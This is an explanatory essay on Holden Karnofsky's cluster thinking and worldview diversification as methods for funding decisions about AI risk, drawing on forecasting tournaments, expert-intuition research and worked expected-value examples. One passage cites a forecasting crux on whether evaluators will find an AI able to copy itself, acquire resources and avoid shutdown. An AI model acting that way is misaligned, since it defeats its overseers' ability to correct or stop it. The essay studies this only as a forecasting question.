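# Cluster thinking and worldview diversification: acting on views about AI that cannot yet be tested

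## Deciding between rival views of AI that cannot yet be tested

Cluster thinking and worldview diversification are two methods for deciding where to give money when nobody can settle the most important questions in time. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the first in 2014 and the second in 2016. Cluster thinking limits how far an uncertain argument can move a decision. Worldview diversification divides a budget among several views of what does the most good. Both apply to philanthropy in general, but risk from artificial intelligence is a hard case for them because well-informed people's estimates of it differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the events that would prove one of them right are decades away or may never happen.

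Suppose a funder has $100 million to allocate. One adviser, who has worked on AI for years, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, or permanently ruin it, before 2100 at about one in five. A second adviser, who has an excellent record of forecasting world events a year or two ahead, puts it at about one in a thousand. These figures are close to real ones, given below. Each adviser can restate the other's arguments fairly, but neither changes their mind. The funder cannot avoid the choice by waiting until 2100 to see who was right, because leaving the money in the bank is also a decision.

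Each adviser's number is a credence, the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Two people can hold different credences after seeing the same evidence without either making an arithmetic error. A funder can use credences to compare grants by calculating each grant's expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a grant that is certain to save 100.

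A worldview is broader than a credence. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) uses the word for a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favours a certain kind of giving. Some of these beliefs concern facts, such as how fast AI will advance. Some are moral, such as how much people who do not exist yet count. Others concern method, such as whether a long chain of plausible steps should ever outweigh a solid record of results. The two advisers may differ on all of these, in which case agreeing on one number would not settle their disagreement.

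### When confident intuition earns trust

People choosing between advisers naturally ask which one is the real expert. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, works out when that question has a useful answer. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick judgements were often right. They expected to disagree and were somewhat surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

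Kahneman and Klein start from the idea that skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a stored pattern, and the pattern supplies the answer. For this to work, the environment must be regular enough that cues go with outcomes ("high-validity", in their term), and the person must have had long practice in it with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A fire commander meets both conditions. A building about to collapse probably gives early signs, and a commander who misreads them soon finds out. A stock-picker fails the first condition, because the price would already reflect any public information that predicted it. Long-range political forecasting fails it too. For this they rely on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found in a study published in 2005 that highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts.

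Confidence is no substitute for these conditions, because people have no inner signal that distinguishes a sound intuition from a faulty one. Their confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, whatever its quality. People therefore tend to be overconfident in judgements based on evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy". For example, an adviser who reads thirty essays that all restate one argument may grow more confident with each essay, even though the later ones add nothing new.

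Long-run questions about AI fail both conditions badly. No one has watched other civilisations build machines cleverer than themselves, so forecasters have no past cases from which to learn the cues. They also can't improve by waiting to see whether their forecasts were right, because the outcomes in question are too extreme to provide useful feedback. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues that supplies the figures above, defines an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

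Both advisers are experts at something, but that does not help much, because each earned their authority on one kind of question and is applying it to another. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when professionals have real skill at some of their tasks and little at others, and they think this is the norm. A machine-learning researcher gets quick feedback on whether a training method works but none on whether governments will respond in time to a dangerous system. The forecaster has a scored record, but on questions with short horizons.

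The concerned adviser may still rely on intuition even if she sets out her argument in steps that anyone can inspect. Each step needs a probability, and where nobody has observed anything like that step, she has to judge the probability herself. Either adviser may still be right, but neither meets the Kahneman and Klein conditions, so the funder cannot tell which of them is right from how sure they are or what else they are good at.

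### Two attempts to bring the camps together

The advisers might agree if they talked for longer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction and whose researchers include Tetlock, has tested this twice.

The first test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts in fields that bear on threats to humanity and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They forecast dozens of questions, explained their reasons to one another and could earn money for persuading others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert put the chance that any cause would bring about a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. In percentage points,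 the groups differed most on AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially moved the other.

Karger and colleagues would find this puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners weighing weak evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when embarrassing feedback is less likely. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The second observation is a problem for the believers. The first is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who expects AI to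 become dangerous in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

Figures such as 0.1% or 20% are much less certain than they look. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, readers pointed out that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that takes extinction risks very seriously. Another reader noted that in the Institute's separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("one in so many") gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought it probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, who had either settled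 views or practice with probabilities, and that seems likely.

The second test was smaller and more intense. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, which describes the study in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy also paid for the study. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, forecast, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

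The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank from a factor of 250 to a factor of about 170, but not all of that change was due to argument. Rosenberg and colleagues report that six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and that three of those six attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

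Misunderstanding does not explain the result either, since each group could summarise the other's case well. So the participants went looking for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's estimates the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate what a fairly good crux looks like in numbers. A concerned participant starts at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the crux event happens, in which case she would drop to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it does not, in which case she would rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to where she began:

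0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

The most likely news would therefore raise her estimate by less than five points. One of the best questions for bringing the camps together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

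The two groups disagreed largely about timing. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outdo humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, to a broader set of terrible outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The participants gave these answers in the spring of 2023 and might well answer differently now, though their views would have to change a lot to close a gap of four centuries that remained after two months of discussion.

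The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a cleverer species has often meant extinction for less clever ones, as it did for large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting. One reader of the study objected that this difference may not reflect a taste for theory, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain what will cause it, and the explanation will have steps in it, while a sceptic can just point to the historical record. I find this a plausible explanation of why the concerned group argued as it did, but it gives the funder no reason to believe multi-step arguments any more than she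 did before.

The sceptics can still favour action. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Two advisers whose credences differ by a factor of 170 can both want some money spent.

### What the resolved questions have settled

Argument did not settle the disagreement, but time might. If one camp were consistently more accurate on questions that do resolve, the funder would have at least some reason to lean towards its view on those that do not. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, has scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects from AI benchmarks to nuclear weapons and the price of hydrogen.

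The scores so far do not show that either camp forecasts better. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The correlations between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters did so by more, which is slight evidence in the experts' favour on that subject.

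The funder should probably give the missing correlation little weight, because the questions were a poor way to identify people with insight into an unprecedented event, whether they think it likely or unlikely. Many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, so forecasters could score well by predicting that little would change. Individual forecasters failed to beat two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and should distinguish better between forecasters. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on machine superintelligence, will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that can match people across the whole range of mental tasks). Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. But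 the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that it is an open question how much accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in someone's forecasts for 2100.

### The default answer

Many people trained in economics or decision theory would tell the funder to average her advisers' credences and then pick the option with the highest expected value, rather than choose between the advisers.

Suppose, for illustration, that her $100 million would fund a research programme that removes one-thousandth of whatever risk there is, and that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The expected number of lives saved is then the credence × 0.001 × 8 billion.

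| Credence in catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned adviser: 20% | 1,600,000 | about $63 |
| Sceptical adviser: 0.12% | 9,600 | about $10,400 |
| Simple average: 10.06% | 804,800 | about $124 |
| Geometric average: 1.55% | about 124,000 | about $807 |

The simple average is barely a compromise, because the concerned adviser's figure almost entirely determines it. It is roughly half that figure, and would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point if the sceptic became ten times more sceptical. A geometric average (multiply the two credences and take the square root) treats the advisers more evenly on a scale of ratios, and makes the programme look more than six times as expensive. The advisers have given the funder no basis for choosing between the two averages. The figure of one-thousandth is the least certain input, yet it scales the answer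 as much as a carefully measured figure would.

The default still has strong points. Pooling opinions works, at least on questions whose answers can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in the tournament improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. Karnofsky also sets out a respectable argument for following expected value wherever it leads, before departing from it. An investor spreads her money because losing everything would be especially bad for her, but a philanthropist who accomplishes nothing does not go bankrupt, so she has less reason to play safe. On this argument, if one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the rest as a guide to giving, even a 1% chance that it is right makes it 100 times better in expectation, and everything should go to it.

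Karnofsky's two proposals part from this default at different points.

In cluster thinking, the expected-value calculation is one perspective among several, alongside others such as expert opinion and the track record of similar projects, and the decision-maker weighs the conclusions from each. A perspective based on uncertain guesses gets only limited influence, however large the stakes it implies, so the $124 in the table could be a reason to choose the programme but not a sufficient one.

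Under worldview diversification, a funder puts significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, though not necessarily in equal shares, rather than giving all its money to its best guess. The case for this depends on strong uncertainty between the worldviews and on diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar given to a cause achieves less than the one before.

### Where the two proposals come from

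Both ideas grew out of practical work in philanthropy. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar and became known for its recommendations in global health. GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs to search more widely, including in causes with less evidence. GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, which was called the Open Philanthropy Project when Karnofsky wrote about worldview diversification in 2016. Karnofsky left the organisation in April 2024, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

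Karnofsky described cluster thinking in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a 2014 post on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Some readers found it odd that GiveWell was seriously considering animal welfare, global catastrophic risks, intellectual property reform and global health all at once, without first settling the moral questions that might have put one of them far ahead. He wrote the post to explain why. He claimed no originality for the idea and listed several people who had said similar things. The post is about comparing causes in general, not just AI. He opens by asking how to compare bednets in sub-Saharan Africa with research on responses to climate change or campaigns against cruelty on factory farms, and his main worked example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that hopes to make space colonisation more likely. By 2016 AI was among the causes,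 and Karnofsky named "potential risks from advanced AI" and farm animal welfare as areas where tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities and much more would bring sharply diminishing returns.

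## Weighing several perspectives and limiting the uncertain ones

Karnofsky never wrote cluster thinking out as a numbered procedure, but his 2014 post on the GiveWell blog and his replies to readers in the comments contain the steps of one:

1. List the perspectives that bear on the decision. One may be an elaborate cost model and another only a rough pattern, such as "plans like this have usually gone badly".
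2. Record which option each perspective favours, and how strongly.
3. Judge how robust each perspective is.
4. Limit each perspective's influence accordingly.
5. Decide by weighing the verdicts against one another, without merging everything into a single model.
6. Go back to the perspectives that clash and look for a mistake.

Karnofsky uses "robustness" to mean roughly the odds that a conclusion would still hold given more information, more intelligence and a better model. A precise estimate may not be robust, since a spreadsheet can give the cost of saving a life to the nearest dollar but leave out the most important factor. Karnofsky admits his definition is loose and offers no test for robustness, so the third step depends on judgement.

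He usually adds what he calls regression to normality, which means that the stranger an argument's practical conclusion is, the more robust the support he asks for. One way to do this is to include "conventional wisdom is correct" among the perspectives.

The last step comes mostly from the comments. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, wrote that when several models give very different answers, people should re-examine their assumptions, much as they would check a sum that looked wrong. He warned that agreement between models means little if someone adjusted them just to produce it. Karnofsky agreed that going back to the models can be very useful.

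### A vaccine charity and a space charity

In Karnofsky's main example, Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Charity B does basic research to make it more likely that people will eventually colonise space. He gives the discounts a sequence thinker might apply but leaves the underlying figures as letters, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose Charity A appears to save 400 lives per $1 million. A sequence thinker halves this estimate because the costs may be understated and the evidence overstated, then halves it again, to 100 lives, because the organisation may be less competent than it looks.

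Charity B spends $1 million a year, and her best guess is that this raises the chance of space colonisation by one in a billion. She values colonisation as highly as saving 10¹⁶ lives, because so many people could live in space. One billionth of 10¹⁶ is 10 million lives. She then takes off 95% because the calculation is speculative, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and 95% because charities like A have a better track record. The share that remains is:

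0.05 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one part in 8,000

Ten million divided by 8,000 is 1,250 lives, so Charity B wins by more than twelve to one. She has discounted Charity B only 2,000 times more heavily than Charity A, and a guess about the value of space colonisation can easily be off by more than that. She has no good evidence for choosing between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁴ lives as that value, and if she had used 10¹⁴, Charity B would have come out at 12.5 lives and lost by eight to one.

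A cluster thinker considers the same facts but keeps them apart.

| Perspective | Favours | Robustness, in Karnofsky's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Charity A's cost per life saved looks very good | A | Fairly high: unlikely to be badly wrong |
| Charity B comes out ahead even after the discounts | B | Low |
| Quality of the organisation | A | Fair |
| Expert opinion | A | Fair |
| Track record of similar charities | A | Fair |

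The cluster thinker chooses Charity A without settling how likely space colonisation is or how much it would be worth. Both thinkers used expected-value calculations, but the sequence thinker turned "experts prefer A" into an 80% discount, which a large enough number can always overcome. The cluster thinker kept it as a separate reason that no number in Charity B's calculation could cancel.

### How the limit works

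Karnofsky writes that an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty should get no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising. A reader could take this to mean that every argument has the same maximum weight. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, raised two cases in the comments that would count against such a rule.

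In Beckstead's first example, refusing to do something would be weird, rude and against company policy, but he can imagine a way in which doing it would cause a nuclear meltdown. He wants a decision procedure that lets him refuse. In his second example, an opera charity is transparent, excellently run and able to use more money, while a vaccination charity is only average in these respects. He worries that Karnofsky's method would make the opera charity too competitive.

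Karnofsky replied that the limit on an argument's weight rises with its certainty. Extremely uncertain arguments can matter only a little, moderately certain ones can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and highly certain ones can matter overwhelmingly if the stakes are overwhelming. An argument can also carry much less weight than its limit allows. Refusing would quite certainly be rude, but rudeness matters so little that even a speculative argument about a meltdown may outweigh it. Karnofsky thought his reply largely dealt with the opera charity too. Because the limit rises with certainty, a robust enough expected-value calculation can settle a decision alone, in which case cluster thinking and sequence thinking give the same answer.

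Cluster thinking limits how much an uncertain claim can affect a decision, but it does not make the claim less probable. Suppose that the funder from the previous section puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% after hearing both advisers, but has little confidence in how she got there. As a cluster thinker, she would keep the figure at 10% and limit how much the whole calculation can affect the grant, however large the stakes. If she lowered the figure to 1% instead, an adviser could restore the original result by arguing that ten times as many lives are at stake.

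An adviser can still increase the argument's influence by making it more robust, which takes more than showing that nobody has found a flaw in it. Karnofsky's example is the case for giving to poor countries instead of rich ones. He and many others took it more seriously after learning that even sceptical cost estimates were impressive and that aid agencies had helped to eradicate smallpox. Both facts make it less likely that the argument is missing something important, though neither answers a specific objection.

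### Testing the reasons for a limit

Karnofsky's first reason is that a single badly wrong number can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together imply that a person should sign up for cryonics, which means paying to have one's body frozen at death in the hope of later revival. He gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If each has a 65% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all ten hold is about 1.3%. But if the correct probability for just one of them is one in 100,000, the chance drops to about one in five million. Leaving out a necessary condition could make the estimate just as wrong.

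Karnofsky infers that correcting such errors will usually push people back towards normal behaviour. This is right for a plan that works only if every step succeeds. It is less clear for AI, because the belief that things will turn out fine can also depend on several steps, such as governments noticing a danger in time, governments agreeing on what to do, and companies complying. Someone who overlooks a weak step will be too relaxed. A model can also leave out a way for a plan to succeed, which makes the plan look worse than it is.

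GiveWell has since faced a related problem in its ordinary charity research. Choosing the programmes with the highest estimates tends to favour those whose estimates are too high by luck, which is known as the optimiser's curse. Salisbury, a researcher at GiveWell, explains that its staff therefore mark down doubtful inputs. For example, one trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their adult income by 10%, and GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, or 1.3%. But marking down inputs cannot fix a model that has the wrong structure, so GiveWell also considers expert opinion and track records outside the model. Salisbury concedes that GiveWell doesn't know whether its adjustments bring it closer to the truth, because it does not observe the true effects. It also has no settled view of how much weight to give the outside factors. A funder of AI safety, who doesn't have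 randomised trials to work from as GiveWell does, can hardly expect to set her limits with more confidence.

Karnofsky's second reason concerns impaired judgement. A drunk person might conclude that jumping from a height has a high expected value. Discounting that conclusion would not help much, since they would choose the discount with the same impaired judgement. They would be safer with an absolute limit on how far they will act on such an argument. The comparison supports firm rules set in advance better than it supports the third step of the procedure, because a drunk person could also misjudge how robust the argument is. Similarly, a funder who worries about being carried away by an exciting argument might do well to decide in advance what evidence she would need for an unusual grant.

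Karnofsky makes a similar argument about harmful means. He thinks the more harm an action does in the short run, the more robust the case for its long-term benefits should be, and he points to violent fanatics who let one overriding goal justify almost anything. He admits that cluster thinking protects only partly against this, since fanatics can overestimate how robust their ideology is, and regression to normality can encourage people to conform to bad beliefs.

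His next two reasons depend on how much the rest of the world knows. First, he expects most of a donation's effects to come through routes nobody has listed, and he thinks expert opinion and common-sense morality often predict the direction of those effects. Second, he compares making unfamiliar decisions to trading in an efficient market. An amateur stock trader should assume her clever idea is worthless because so many skilled people are already looking for such ideas, and a donor who knows little about a subject should be similarly wary of departing from common practice.

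These two reasons apply unevenly to AI. Common-sense rules such as "don't deceive the people you work with" come from long experience of how people react, which is still relevant to work on AI. Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that expert forecasts of AI catastrophe lack this sort of grounding. The market comparison is even weaker, because a trader who spots a mispriced share can make money by correcting the price, but nobody makes much money by correcting the world's neglect of a risk to future generations. Karnofsky's version of the argument allows for this, since it makes efficiency depend on how much talent and effort people put into finding good opportunities.

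He also favours cluster thinking because it encourages exploration, though he expects this reason to persuade the fewest people. In his experience, sequence thinkers tend to settle on a best guess and act on it. If they look for more information, they concentrate on the few numbers that dominate their model, which are often the hardest to learn about, such as the value of colonising space. Cluster thinkers see many decisions as close, so they can gain from resolving any of several uncertainties. Advocates who have to persuade cluster thinkers also have a reason to strengthen their arguments. This is a claim about people's habits. Expected-value reasoning does not require a sequence thinker to behave this way, since she could calculate what new information would be worth and seek it out.

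### Why sequence thinking still matters

Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking even more than it needs more cluster thinking. He believes most people defer far too much to what seems normal. A chain of explicit steps can lead someone to an idea that experts and precedent would have ruled out, and other people can check each step. He also suspects that people who rely on cluster thinking have sensible opinions on subjects they barely know but improve less with study, whereas people who rely on sequence thinking start with naive questions and eventually understand more.

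He gives himself as an example of someone who set these limits too tightly. He at first resisted arguments about the gains from letting people move between countries, and about the most worrying global catastrophic risks, because they looked to him like naive chains of logic. He later decided that people had researched these arguments much more thoroughly than he had realised.

He compromises by using sequence thinking to generate and examine ideas and cluster thinking to make the final choice. He allows one exception, for new ideas that are promising but probably flawed. A funder can reasonably back such an idea, even when her other perspectives count against it, if the grant will help people test and improve it and doesn't displace a better grant. GiveWell's early supporters did something like this. GiveWell's first cost estimates were far too optimistic, but supporting its recommendations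 helped it grow and produce better ones.

### Evidence from forecasting

Karnofsky also argues that successful forecasters work more like cluster thinkers. He quotes the election forecaster Nate Silver, who uses Philip Tetlock's distinction between "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. Tetlock told Silver that foxes often do in their own heads what a group of hedgehogs would do together.

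The distinction comes from Tetlock's study of political experts, which Kahneman and Klein also relied on. The study ran for almost 20 years, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock gave each expert three possible outcomes of a political or economic event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each one seemed. Tetlock then scored calibration (whether outcomes rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether the expert gave higher ratings to outcomes that happened than to those that didn't).

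The Long Now Foundation (2007) counts 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, whereas WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000 predictions, probably because each question called for three ratings. Tetlock said in an interview that his major finding was the experts' serious overconfidence (Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). Foxes did better than hedgehogs, but Tetlock did not assign anyone a way of thinking, so other traits may explain some of the foxes' success.

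Silver also cites evidence that groups forecast better than individuals. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, too, the median forecast beat individual forecasters by a wide margin. This is partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. If one forecaster is 20 points too high and another is 10 points too low, their average is only 5 points too high.

However, all this evidence is about combining predictions, while cluster thinking combines decisions. The funder could average her advisers' credences, as a good forecaster might, and then choose the option with the highest expected value. After this averaging, the research programme in the previous section's example would still cost only about $124 per life, so pooling predictions does not limit the influence of an extreme view.

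A forecasting method can also score well on thousands of ordinary questions and still be a poor guide to rare disasters, because forecasting scores barely penalise some mistakes that matter a great deal to a funder. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10% and a forecaster says 1%. Under the Brier score, a common measure that squares the forecaster's error, this mistake adds 0.09² = 0.0081 to the expected penalty, on a scale from 0 to 1. A funder who makes the same mistake underestimates the value of preventing the event by a factor of ten.

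In the same part of his post, Karnofsky gives a better argument for a limit. If one component of a forecasting system gave an answer 10¹⁰ times as large as the other components' answers, the system's designers would suspect a coding error. An astonishing result is some evidence of a mistake, and a funder has the same reason to suspect one when a single calculation gives a far larger value than the rest.

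Research on pooling also has a result that seems to point the other way, which is that pooled forecasts often become more accurate when researchers move them further from 50%. Suppose that three forecasters each start at 50%, and each then finds a different, independent clue that raises their estimate to 70%. The average is 70%, which is too low because each forecaster has only one of the clues. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had all three should put the odds at 343 to 27, or about 93%.

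Making a forecast more extreme pushes it further in the direction the group already leans, which is different from giving the most extreme forecaster more weight. The funder's advisers lean towards zero, so squaring the odds, for example, would turn their average of about 10% into about 1.2%. The right adjustment depends on how much of the forecasters' evidence is independent, which researchers can estimate by checking past forecasts against what happened. The funder can't do that for extinction. Her advisers have also shared their arguments already and probably have little independent evidence left to combine, so she has no good reason to make their average more extreme.

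Tetlock's work and the research on pooling give her a reason to consult several perspectives and to distrust confidence, but they don't show how tightly to limit the influence of an argument about an event whose forecasts can never be scored.

### The danger of rationalisation

Karnofsky notes that intelligent cluster thinkers sometimes give a single weak reason when asked why they hold a view. He suspects that they are often weighing many considerations that they can't easily put into words. Helen Toner, later known for her work on AI policy, replied in the comments that this looks very similar to rationalisation, in which a person who loses one argument produces another, and asked how anyone could tell the two apart.

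Beckstead was at least as worried about fooling himself. Someone with ten arguments for a view can lose one and say that nine remain, and critics rarely have the patience to refute several at once. He suggested that a good cluster thinker should re-examine the others whenever one argument is seriously weakened.

Karnofsky acknowledged the danger. He said that he often mistakes one for the other, in both directions, and that he gives a person's view intermediate weight while he works out which it is. He added that people can rationalise with sequence thinking too, but that its openness may help protect them if they seek out criticism. His reply is candid but does not solve the problem. Sequence thinkers can also choose guesses that lead to the answer they want, though a critic can see which guess to dispute.

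Beckstead's suggestion matters most when arguments share a source. A sceptic about AI risk might say that most experts are unconcerned, that newspapers treat the idea as fringe and that governments are doing little about it. If the journalists and officials are relying on the experts, these three points are one argument, and a change in expert opinion would undermine all of them.

Writing the arguments down helps with this. *tlevin's Quick takes* describes putting all the arguments about a decision into one spreadsheet. When somebody offered an opinion, tlevin could check whether the argument was already there. A persuasive restatement might raise the argument's score from 4 to 5, but it did not get a new row. A funder could do the same and record her scores before she sees which option they favour. She could still cheat, but she would be more likely to notice.

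### A partial policy win

Suppose the funder is considering a campaign for a law that would make companies test their most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities before release. Her concerned adviser objects that testing will not prevent a catastrophe without an international agreement to stop building dangerous systems, and he gives that agreement only a 10% chance. In his model, the law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a further 2 percentage points if the agreement happens, and would otherwise achieve nothing. The law's expected benefit is therefore 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 percentage points.

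But the law might also help without an agreement, for example if a test led one company to hold back a dangerous system. If that possibility is worth half a point, it adds 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 points, more than twice the benefit in the adviser's model. The adviser mistakenly left this out of his model, but a careful sequence thinker could have included it. A cluster thinker would be less exposed to the mistake, because she would never have let one model rule out the grant.

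*Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking* describes the disagreement as one between people who think each bit of work helps a little, like a brick added to a wall, and people who think partial work is almost useless, like half a bridge. The post gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as an example of bridge thinking, because MIRI openly calls for an international treaty on AI and believes that anything less would be insufficient. People who write safety standards for AI tests usually take the wall approach. One commenter pointed out that the two sides can agree on how high the risk is and still disagree about how much the next bit of effort would reduce it. Another brought up climate change, where a treaty, the Paris Agreement, has not solved the problem, and its negotiators relied on thousands of people doing unglamorous work such as designing instruments to measure gases in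 ice cores.

Small wins may also affect the chance of larger ones. tlevin, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving but posts in a personal capacity, argued in April 2024 that effective people in Washington tend to look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later. tlevin also argued that radical proposals can make their supporters look unreasonable, but admitted to not knowing of much systematic evidence either way. A self-described "longtime DC person" disagreed in a reply, saying that Congress now passes few bills and that the ones it passes tend to be large. Another person who replied had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, and none had complained of ideas that were too radical. One reply cited research suggesting that radical activists can increase public support for moderate demands, and some evidence of the opposite.

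The funder therefore has one model on which the law is nearly worthless, a plausible account of how it could help by itself, some encouraging precedents from other fields and conflicting reports from Washington. She should give the adviser's model some weight, but a claim that partial measures achieve nothing needs very robust support to justify ruling them out, and this claim lacks it. The funder has reason to fund the campaign unless it would seriously damage the prospects of an agreement, perhaps by convincing legislators that they had already dealt with the problem.

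She can use sequence thinking to work out how much damage would outweigh the law's benefits. If an agreement would by itself cut the risk by 10 points, the law would do more harm than good only if it reduced the chance of an agreement from 10% to below about 4.3%. All these figures are guesses, so they should not decide the grant, but she can ask people who know the legislators whether the law would reduce the chance that much.

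## The arithmetic of limiting an argument's weight

The informal procedure for cluster thinking gives no rule for setting the limit on an uncertain argument's weight. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, a technical note published alongside his blog post, Karnofsky (2014) tried to show that such a limit can follow from ordinary reasoning about probability. He warned that his model might be badly flawed.

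Karnofsky begins with two bets that each pay $100, one if a fair coin comes up heads and the other if a certain business goes public. The investor knows very little about the business. Her best guess is that it has a 60% chance of going public, which she cuts to 50% to be cautious. Both bets then have an expected value of $50, but he thinks the second figure should carry less weight. If she learned more about the business, she might arrive at a very different number, whereas nothing she could learn about a fair coin would change the $50.

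Suppose she has several models of the same action, where a model is any way of estimating the action's value, and numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on. For model i:

- eᵢ is the expected value of the action according to that model.
- fᵢ is the figure the model would give if someone corrected its mistakes and added whatever it leaves out. Nobody knows fᵢ.
- Fᵢ is a probability distribution over the possible values of fᵢ, with its mean at eᵢ.
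- uᵢ is the standard deviation of Fᵢ. If Fᵢ is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, fᵢ has about a two-in-three chance of being within uᵢ of eᵢ.

The uncertainty uᵢ is different from the spread of outcomes. The coin pays either $0 or $100, but its u is close to zero. If all the distributions are normal and the models' errors are independent, the combined estimate is:

(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

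Each estimate has a weight of 1/u², so doubling a model's uncertainty cuts its weight to a quarter.

Karnofsky imagines that the investor also has a poor record, with only a third of her past bets paying off. To put invented numbers on this, suppose her record suggests that she will lose $10 on an offer like these, with a u of $20. If her calculation for the coin has a u of $1, the combined estimate is $49.85, so she should take the bet. If her calculation for the business has a u of $60, the result is:

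(50/3,600 − 10/400) ÷ (1/3,600 + 1/400) = −$4

She should therefore turn the business down, even though both calculations gave $50.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The formula does not by itself limit how far an argument can move the estimate. Suppose a funder's experience suggests that a grant of a certain size does 1 unit of good, with a u of 1. This is her prior, or what she would expect before hearing any argument about this particular grant. An adviser then argues that the grant will do e units of good. If the argument's u is also 1, the combined estimate is (1 + e)/2, which grows without limit as e increases.

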